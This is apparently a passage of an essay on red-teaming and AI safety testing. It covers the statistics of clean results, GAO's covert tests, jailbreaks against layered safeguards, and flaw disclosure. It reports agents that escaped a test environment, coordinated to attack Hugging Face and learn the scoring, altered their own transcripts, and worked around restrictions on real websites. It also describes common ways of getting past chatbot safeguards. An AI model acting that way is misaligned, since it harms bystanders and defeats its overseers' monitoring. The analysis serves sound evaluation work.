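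*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The method accounts for questions of unequal difficulty by estimating the properties of each question together with those of each model. Three factors explained most of the differences among models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover a model's score. The method could make scores easier to interpret, but it still relies on answers that somebody has marked as safe or unsafe.

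### Harms with no agreed test

For some harms, people disagree about which answers count as harmful. Suppose one grandmother asks the bookshop's chatbot for a present for an eight-year-old boy, and it suggests books about football and dinosaurs. Another asks for a present for an eight-year-old girl, and it suggests books about ponies and ballet. Some people would call this stereotyping, while others would call it a reasonable guess from what children of that age usually buy. Nobody can measure a judge's true positive rate for stereotyping until somebody decides which view is right. Stereotyping is one of the harms that Feffer and colleagues called dissentive.

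The shop could write its own rule, for example that the lists for boys and girls must share at least half their titles. Two judges would then reach the same verdict, and the shop could track its rate from month to month. But a critic could accept every verdict and still reject the rule. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly definition, under which a reply is harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. A rule that works in one place may also fail in another. A definition of toxic speech based on American usage, for example, would give misleading results for a product used in Britain.

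One solution is to measure only what people agree on. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a safety index that covers harms almost everyone condemns, such as help with offensive hacking. The index gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. It deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, though the company intends to add such areas later. The audit of AI judges similarly assembled a set of 41 requests on which judges were more reliable, averaging 70% accuracy.

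This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means that a number called a "safety index" doesn't measure stereotyping. A buyer using it to compare two models could easily assume that it does.

### What a current test can support

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test by Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse on six models. People wrote the prompts, each a single message, to cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge recorded a violation if the reply was suited to attack rather than defence and was specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. All the closed frontier models stayed under 16%, and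 the best two were under 1%.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what a safety test measured and what claims that supports. Scale measured how often one judge flagged replies to one collection of single messages. The figures are strong evidence that the worst model complied with these prompts far more often than the best two. With 1,849 prompts, chance would typically move the 44% by only about two percentage points. Judge error is also unlikely to explain the gap. If the worst model and one of the best two had both really produced violations on 30% of the prompts, the judge would have had to miss more than 96% of the safer-looking model's violations for it to score under 1%.

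The gap between the best two models is too small to show which is safer, because a few wrong verdicts could reverse their order. A rate under 1% limits how many false alarms there could be, but we can infer much less from it about how many violations the judge missed. If the judge caught only half of the real violations, the true rate could be nearly 2%. Changing the mix of prompts could also change every figure, as could changing the instructions given to testers.

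The 44% does not measure the chance that a criminal would succeed with the model's help. Oathout and colleagues say that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, and they recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs software, with cyber experts judging what it builds. A test of single messages does none of this, so it could understate the help a patient attacker would get. It could also overstate the danger, because a reply can be specific enough to act on and still contain code that fails. And since the 44% comes from one model, it is weak evidence for the broader claim that open-weight models answer much of what frontier models refuse.

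The violation rate also doesn't measure whether the best models are useful to defenders. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and give the example of a port scan, which finds open entry points on a network that a security team could close or an attacker could use. A model that refused to run the scan for either would have a perfect violation rate, even though it had failed the security team.

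Scale sells this kind of testing to AI labs, businesses and public bodies, so it has a commercial reason to publish results that make testing look necessary, and perhaps a reason to avoid embarrassing its customers. These incentives don't make the figures wrong, but they are a good reason to want the judge's error rates for each model, and enough of the prompts and replies for someone else to check them. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that outsiders often can't repair a flawed comparison unless the testers kept very detailed records.

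### When one success is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize only red-teaming that produces rates for comparison. Much red-teaming instead aims to show that a failure can happen or to discover one that nobody had thought of. If a tester gets the bookshop's chatbot to reveal a real customer's card number, the shop has a problem whether it took her one try or 392. To demonstrate it, she needs a saved conversation and a way to confirm that the number is genuine, but not a representative set of prompts.

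The number of tries still affects how urgent the problem is. A rate becomes useful again once the shop has added a filter and wants to know whether it helped. The tester then has to repeat the attack with the same goals, the same number of tries and a judge that is equally reliable on the new replies, which may look quite different from the old ones. If she gets no card numbers the second time, she has to consider separately how much a run of failures can prove.

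## What a clean result does and does not show

Suppose the tester spends a week trying to get another card number out of the bookshop's chatbot and fails every time. Her earlier success proved that the chatbot had a flaw, but these failures can't prove that it now has none, because she can send only a tiny fraction of the messages others might think of.

CSET makes the same point about red-teaming in general, and recommends treating results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". In the bookshop, those conditions are one version of the chatbot, one filter, one tester, one week and the cover stories she thought of. CSET also warns that people often take a company's promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. Testing only measures a model's safety, and the model becomes safer only if someone repairs it.

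A clean result is still evidence. A competent tester would probably have found an easy flaw within a week, so finding none makes easy flaws less likely. Statisticians can quantify this under some strong assumptions.

### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose testers pick 3,000 messages at random from those that customers send, and none of the replies is harmful. Call the chatbot's true failure rate *p*. If the tries are independent, the chance of a clean result is

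(1 - *p*)^3,000.

If *p* is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%, so a chatbot that fails once in every thousand messages would pass the test only about one time in 20. A worse one would pass even less often. A statistician would therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of clean tries.

A popular chatbot might handle ten million messages a day, so even a rate of 0.1% would affect 10,000 of them. The table shows how the limit changes with the size of the test.

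| Clean tries | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, not predictions, and the true rate might be zero. But to bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million clean tries, which is as many messages as the chatbot handles in three days.

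Because of this difference in scale, small tests can miss failures that appear after release, even when the test messages closely resemble real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to learn more from a small test. The researchers estimate how likely each message is to produce a harmful reply, rather than recording only whether it did, and use the riskiest messages to forecast what will happen with a much larger number of messages. A message with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for chlorine gas would look safe in an ordinary test, but the researchers would treat it as a warning.

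The limit of 0.1% also depends on the 3,000 tries being independent. If the testers instead send 100 messages 30 times each, and each message either always works or never does, the repeats add no information. The testers have then effectively made only 100 tries, and the limit rises to about 3%. Even with 3,000 independent tries, if the judge detects only half of the harmful replies, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, or 20,000 failures a day.

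### When attackers choose the messages

Even a correctly calculated limit does not hold when people send messages unlike the tested ones. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one customer message in a million would make the chatbot reveal a card number, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including such a message, so the test will almost certainly come back clean.

An attacker looks for a message that works rather than picking one at random, then sends it repeatedly and may post it online. If 20,000 of the next day's ten million messages are copies of hers, the chatbot could fail 20,000 times, twice the supposed maximum, even though the testers calculated that maximum correctly. A larger sample of ordinary messages wouldn't solve the problem, because the limit would still apply only to ordinary messages.

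The mismatch can also favour the shop. A red team's messages are usually more hostile than a customer's, so 3,000 clean replies to determined attackers might mean a failure rate well below 0.1% in everyday use. This isn't certain either, because participants at DEF CON had more success with questions based on false assumptions, which customers might also ask, than with a well-known trick.

CSET suggests supplementing red-teaming with a trial release to a small group of users, so that testers can see how people use the product. This should improve the estimate for ordinary customers. It won't help much with criminals, who are unlikely to join a trial and reveal their methods.

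### Four covert tests by a US watchdog

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tried to get four chatbots to help plan attacks, without telling the chatbots' makers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, describes what happened.

With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Investigators ran four tests, one on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

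All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, and each took less than 12 hours. The information included methods and specific targets, and in three cases a suggested time. Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that GAO describes as common.

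GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to a GAO official quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that investigators found roads in the wrong place in one case and high walls blocking the view of the targets in another.

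GAO's four successes are strong evidence that each product had a serious weakness. The companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, so either their testing missed these weaknesses or the companies did not adequately fix the ones it found.

The tests can't show how often such attempts succeed, because GAO ran each platform only once. They also can't show which platform is safest, because no platform faced both scenarios and GAO concealed which platform produced which plan. Anthropic objected to comparing the models at all, according to FedScoop. Mascaro reports that the company conceded that persistent users can extract harmful material by lying about why they want it, but said it could not verify GAO's findings.

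GAO also did not test whether the plans would work from start to finish. It asked experts which parts it could test safely and tested those. A sound plan can still fail because the person following it is careless, becomes discouraged or attracts police attention.

It is also unclear how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary of the method doesn't mention a comparison group that planned the same attacks without a chatbot, so the time saved is less certain than the fact that all four platforms helped.

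GAO's findings also cover only the versions it tested. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since. Only repeating the tests could show whether the current versions still have the same flaws.

Changing the tester can also change the result. In March 2026, the campaign group Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test of ten chatbots in which testers posed as 13-year-olds. Eight helped to plan violent attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The other two didn't, but a clean result against a supposed teenager is weak evidence of how they would respond to a patient adult who knows how to get round safeguards.

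### A product that keeps changing

A developer can make a clean result obsolete by releasing a new version. Further training may weaken a refusal that used to work, or give the model an ability that makes the same failure more dangerous. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network for simulated cyberattacks that was harder than any of its previous ones. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat it. Any safety assessment that relied on an older model's inability to break into such a network would have needed revising.

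New tools can have the same effect even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot passes all its tests and the shop then lets it issue refunds. A customer who talks it into promising her £500 can now get the money, whereas before she would have got only the promise.

Many tests consist of single messages, so they can miss harms that appear over long use. If each message has an independent 0.1% chance of producing a harmful reply, a conversation of 200 messages has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. The real figure could be higher or lower, since earlier messages influence later replies. If an agent stores notes between conversations, a false instruction that gets into its notes on Monday may also affect what it does on Friday.

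The most troublesome possibility is that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In that case, more testing of the same kind wouldn't help, because even three million clean tries would establish a very low failure rate only during tests. Testers can try to make their tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, but it's hard to know whether they have succeeded.

Records of a model's behaviour can mislead as well. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, describes agents that had tried to "cover their tracks" and alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. Manning's colleague Alan Chan said the AI tools that investigators used to review those agents' records were "super, super unreliable". If a judge relies on such records, a clean result may mean only that the agent left no evidence.

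### When testing does the damage

Manning was describing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the following month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this kind of cooperation.

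OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the evaluation, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Testers have good reasons to remove safeguards when they want to know what a model can do, but the copy they test is then more dangerous than the public one. Gioino reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests run without the safety monitoring used on public versions. Chan argued that the evaluations labs publish may not represent how the labs use their models. A clean result for the public product is no evidence that an internal copy with fewer safeguards is safe.

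Anthropic published another report in October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

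Government testers at AISI had a similar problem. They gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had resumed most of its work, after tightening controls on internet access, adding monitoring during the tests and reassessing how it designs them.

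These precautions seem necessary, since people who never agreed to take part in a test shouldn't be hurt by it. But they make some failures harder to find. The actions that Anthropic and AISI reported depended on the agents having real websites and real people to act on. An agent in a sealed copy of the internet may never meet the situation that would cause it to fail, so a clean result from a sealed test is weaker evidence about how it will behave online. Testers can make their imitation websites more realistic and monitor agents closely after release, but neither fully replaces seeing what an agent does in a live setting.

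### What repeated testing can achieve

Given this evidence, it is unrealistic to expect red-teaming to certify a chatbot as safe. Months before the covert tests, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse and that safeguards need continuous development. A more realistic aim is to make attacks more difficult.

Suppose, as in the calculation for 3,000 clean tries, that a certain kind of attack works less than 0.1% of the time. An attacker who keeps repeating it then needs more than 1,000 tries on average for one success. At two minutes a try, that takes over 33 hours, during which the company has many chances to notice and close the account. This would discourage a bored teenager, but probably not a gang that can automate the work. It also won't discourage anyone who can copy a successful message from somebody else.

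The GAO tests give some idea of the effort involved. Kevin Walsh, a GAO official quoted by FedScoop, said the agency had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. Its representatives said that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh called this "almost showing off their safeguards".

Those three thirds add up to the whole, leaving no share for the replies that contained the attack plan. The fractions may have been rough, or the company may have counted parts of the plan as benign because each looked harmless by itself. Either way, a success rate per message would have made the safeguards look excellent, even though the investigators got the plan.

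There are some signs that attacks now take more effort. Gray Swan's chief executive thinks this is true of attacks on agents. Some safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests, which shows that stronger defences are possible, but not that every company's are improving. However, GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours per platform with common techniques, which one patient person could manage. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

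Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes that "any single protection can be defeated". Red-teaming suits this approach well. A tester who gets past the model's refusals can show whether the filter catches the reply, and one who gets past both can show how long the company takes to shut down the account. The company can learn from each finding which layer to strengthen, even if the next attacker finds another way through.

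Companies can also measure whether a repair has made an attack harder. CSET suggests comparing the prompts that defeat different versions of a model by their edit distance, the number of character or word changes needed to turn one into the other. If the proofreading story works on the repaired chatbot after the tester changes two words, the repair was superficial. If she has to write a new story, the repair at least blocks the old one and its close variations. CSET recommends repeating these tests regularly because the model, its safeguards and the people testing them all change.

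## What happens after a flaw is found

The tester who got a real card number out of the bookshop's chatbot has proved that a flaw exists, but somebody else has to fix it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division of labour at Microsoft, where the red team only identifies risks and the product teams fix them. This helps testers stay independent of the people whose work they criticise, but it also means they can't make anyone act.

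### From report to repair

The shop's engineers first try to reproduce the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this harder with AI harms than with ordinary bugs, because a chatbot may refuse a request it granted earlier. The engineers also need to know exactly which system the tester was using. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that Claude comes in many versions and modes, and that people reach it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms they examined identify the system only by the model's name.

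Some companies reject reports of failures they can't reliably reproduce. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". The rule saves staff time, but it could exclude a request that works once in a hundred tries, and an attacker who can automate the attempts can succeed at that rate.

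Next, the flaw gets a severity rating, which the company that made the product normally assigns, even when an outsider found the flaw. Google considers both the impact and the probability of an AI flaw, and Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI systems. Any sensible scheme would rate a leaked card number high and a leaked ending low.

The bookshop then has to choose a response, and different people control different options. Only the supplier that trained the model can retrain it. The shop's own engineers can add a filter that blocks anything resembling a card number. They could also cut the chatbot off from payment records, but the manager who wanted it to handle refunds would have to agree. Only the owner can take the chatbot offline until the repair is ready. The shop can also accept the risk, as GitHub does with some AI flaws it regards as a "security/usability trade-off".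 For the card number, cutting off access is the best choice, because the chatbot would then have no card number to reveal.

At a large developer, more steps separate the testers from the final decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, outlines the company's process. Staff write an internal report on a new model's safeguards, and a Safety Advisory Group uses it to make a recommendation. The company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

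After the repair, the testers repeat the attack. OpenAI, for example, used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being rewritten for each one. The best one it found got GPT-5.6 Sol to complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%, though this result applies only to that attack. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities.

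Finally, the shop has to decide whom to tell. The customer whose number leaked and other shops that use the same chatbot have an obvious claim to be told. If the shop hired a team, the rules of engagement should already settle this. Sinha and colleagues also want the client to let testers publish after a grace period. Without such an agreement, the client usually decides.

### Why many flaws have no patch

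A simple software update fixed one of the flaws Microsoft found. An AI application for processing videos relied on an outdated piece of ordinary software, which an attacker could exploit by uploading a specially made file.

The proofreading story that got the chatbot to give away an ending is a different kind of problem, because there is no single faulty line that a programmer could delete. A trained network consists of billions of numbers, and each reply depends on many of them. The supplier can train the model on examples of the story followed by refusals, which adjusts many of the numbers slightly. The model will then probably refuse requests that use that story or similar ones, but it may still give away the ending to someone who says she is translating the back cover into Welsh.

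Training a model to refuse more can make it less useful, and vice versa. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous requests, down from 95.8% for its predecessor, while the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI acknowledged the "slight safety regression" and released the model with other safeguards.

Companies and outside researchers disagree about how much companies can repair. Google told researchers that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and has said fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both could be right, since a company may be able to block known attacks quickly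 and still have no way to rule out new ones.

Flaws are even harder to repair when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The developer can release a corrected version but can't recall copies already downloaded. Anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it and run it without filters. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest allowing more time before publicising flaws in such models, and coordinating with more of the people affected.

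Ordinary computing also has flaws that can't be patched. Sinha and colleagues cite the Spectre weaknesses in processors and the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. The protocol is inherently insecure, but too many networks depend on it for anyone to replace it, so engineers try to make attacks harder, as they do with Spectre.

Sinha and colleagues recommend that red teams report an unpatchable flaw as a class and treat each known attack as a separate flaw within it. At the bookshop, the class might be "the chatbot accepts false claims about who is asking", and the proofreading story would be its first entry. An engineer who blocks that story could then close the entry without anyone thinking the whole problem was solved.

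Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly conclude, in the last of their eight lessons, that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They recommend "break-fix cycles", meaning repeated rounds of attack and repair. Two other lessons also concern what follows a finding: harms to people are widespread but difficult to measure, and language models amplify old security risks and add new ones. The other five concern the search itself. Testers should first get to know the system and its uses, remember that simple attacks often work, and avoid confusing red-teaming with running a benchmark. Automation helps them cover more ground, but human judgement is still crucial.

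### What layers of defence can achieve

Developers respond to flaws they can't patch by layering several imperfect safeguards. In GPT-5.6 Sol, the first layer is the model's training to refuse. A second system monitors the model's internal activity and can pause a reply while another system checks whether it is harmful. A separate model screens suspicious conversations and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban the accounts of users who repeatedly try to get past these safeguards.

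OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases in a deliberately difficult test. The model's own training failed 5.7% of the time on the dangerous biology requests. If the monitor caught the same share of those requests as it did in its test, and the two layers failed independently, only about 0.3% of requests would get past both (5.7% × 5.2%). However, a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the monitor, so the true figure could be much higher. OpenAI trains the two separately to make shared failures less likely. The monitoring system was weaker on cybersecurity, where it caught 80.6% of cases.

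Layered safeguards seem to make attacks take more time and money. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's AISI could bypass every system it had tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, for the two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, the testers found no universal jailbreak that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. That price would deter most individuals, though probably not a well-funded criminal group.

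### Findings that changed a product, and one that stopped a release

In 2025, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. By combining ordinary security flaws with agent hijacking, they could in some conditions control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

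CAISI and AISI also tested the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes one kind of attack in which testers broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer passage. The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak until it became universal. Burges Salmon reports that Anthropic improved individual filters and also changed the design of its safeguards, a more substantial response than blocking one attack.

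Four private organisations spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. However, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and released the model in July 2026. AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

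OpenAI's main argument for releasing the model is that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who gets past one safeguard will probably run into another. It also argues that wide access helps defenders find and repair weaknesses in their own software. AISI's results weaken the first argument, because some of its jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. But AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning, see the exact wording of the policy and watch live how the filters labelled each message, none of which real attackers can do. Its results are therefore strong evidence that the safeguards had serious gaps, but weaker evidence of how quickly a criminal would find them.

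Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the US government, not Anthropic, cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly after someone found a narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks. Access has since resumed.

### What developers disclose

Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 led to published examples of harmful behaviour. One developer released its full set of attacks, and the other two gave selected examples. None of the organisers disclosed the full cost. They often gave so few details of their repairs that an outsider couldn't tell whether they had fixed the problems.

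Disclosure has improved since then, at least at OpenAI. The company's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for new language, image and voice models, and updates for models already in use. The card for GPT-5.6 reports an attack's success rate before and after a fix and states that AISI got through in every round. A buyer can learn much more from this than from a statement that experts red-teamed the model.

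There are still large gaps. OpenAI doesn't name the four private organisations or say how many flaws they found, so a reader can't judge how much it means that the company dealt with all of them. Its public account of the safeguards summarises a longer internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but a poor reason to withhold the number of findings, the cost of the tests or a list of the risks that nobody examined. Feffer and colleagues think developers could safely disclose more about costs, and want them to identify the important risks they knowingly left untested.

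### When the developer controls the testing

A developer often chooses its testers, pays them, decides what they may see, rates their findings and edits the public account. This can affect the results even when everyone is honest. A testing company that hopes for another contract has a reason to describe a flaw as manageable, and an employee has a reason to avoid delaying a launch. Feffer and colleagues warn that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release. Outside teams may be more willing to recommend it, but they usually have no power to enforce the recommendation.

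Long relationships have advantages too. OpenAI prefers testers who have worked on several of its launches, because they already understand its policies and safeguards. Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but they still need its cooperation. For AISI's biosecurity tests, for example, OpenAI had to provide unreleased safeguards and models with some protections removed.

Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are and set their own timetables for repairs. He and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their rating criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how often this happened. FAR.AI tests models for developers, so Gleave has an interest in giving testers more influence, but the proposal would also make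 it easier to check whether FAR.AI exaggerates its findings.

Publishing outside reports in full is a simpler check. OpenAI's card summarizes an evaluation by METR and links to METR's report, so a reader can compare the two.

### Where an outsider can report a flaw

If an ordinary customer, rather than a hired tester, discovers the card number, she may have nowhere to report it. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the AI vendors they studied had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. About 40% ran bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Of the 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid for them on the same scale as ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

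Whether a vendor accepts a report depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Nine of the 10 policies that mentioned stealing a model accepted such reports, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted those. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This makes sense if the user gets a rude poem, but a jailbreak that helps her build a bomb puts other people at risk.

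Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the largest developers offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants had to be accepted first and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred them from discussing even repaired flaws without its consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (later renamed SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

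Anthropic opened a better channel for reporting flaws after the suspension of Fable 5. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak for that model without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological weapons. Anthropic has also published a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale could make it harder for a company to play down a finding.

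Someone who finds a flaw that affects several models may have to fill in a different form for each developer. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, which had between seven and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The group also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Its free tool, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and produces one standard report that the finder can send to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies. For child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence, the tool directs people to the proper authorities instead.

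OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the tool's design, and several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and the tool can't make developers read the reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to go further. It would rate each flaw, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and let the finder publish after a limited time. It would also publish how long developers took to repair flaws. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. The main danger is that a store of reports on unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping reports, but a clearinghouse that followed each repair would have to keep and protect them.

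### Legal protection for researchers

People who test a model without permission may break its terms of use even if they intend to report what they find. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, few had kept the promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes how companies also blocked research through restrictive terms or suspended researchers who reported flaws.

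In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes a version in which companies would agree not to sue or otherwise penalise good-faith researchers. In return, researchers would protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

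US law still only partly protects researchers. The Copyright Office has not granted an exemption for AI research, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains. Researchers may therefore face claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks, or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. The law protects security research more strongly than research into other problems, such as bias.

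Companies can fill part of the gap themselves. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour promise in January 2026 for them to use with AI researchers. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* adds that it builds on a similar promise for ordinary software, which many companies had already adopted. Piao and colleagues had found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. But these clauses may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak if the same policy excludes jailbreaks.

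A company's promise also binds only that company. If the bookshop promised not to sue customers who test its chatbot in good faith, the model's supplier could still object, and the promise wouldn't bind a prosecutor either.

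## Harms that no single output reveals

Bug bounties and reporting forms are useful only to people who have something to report, such as a saved conversation in which a chatbot reveals a card number. Some harms leave no such record. Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI tool to choose applicants for interview, and the tool selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women. A rejected woman can't tell from her own result that anything is wrong, because the tool also rejected most of the men.

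Friedler and colleagues argued in 2023 that red-teaming by itself can't deal with harms like this. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly:

1. A red team looks for an interaction, such as a prompt and a reply, that people can recognise as a failure.
2. Some harms occur although no interaction looks like a failure.
3. Red-teaming alone therefore can't find those harms.
4. Finding a harm doesn't remedy it, so red-teaming alone can't remedy even the harms it does find.

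*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls current red-teaming practice "elicitation-centric" because exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. The paper is mainly concerned with whether anyone could use that content, but a team that stops at the first bad reply will also miss harm that appears only across 10,000 ordinary replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists finding worst-case behaviour as an advantage of red-teaming. That may not help in the supermarket's case, where the problem is a difference between two averages and the worst single decision may look no worse than the others.

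The fourth step needs little defence, since a red team usually has no power to change the product. Gillespie and colleagues add that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find ever get fixed. Most of the argument therefore depends on the second step and on how many harms fit it.

### When red-teaming works

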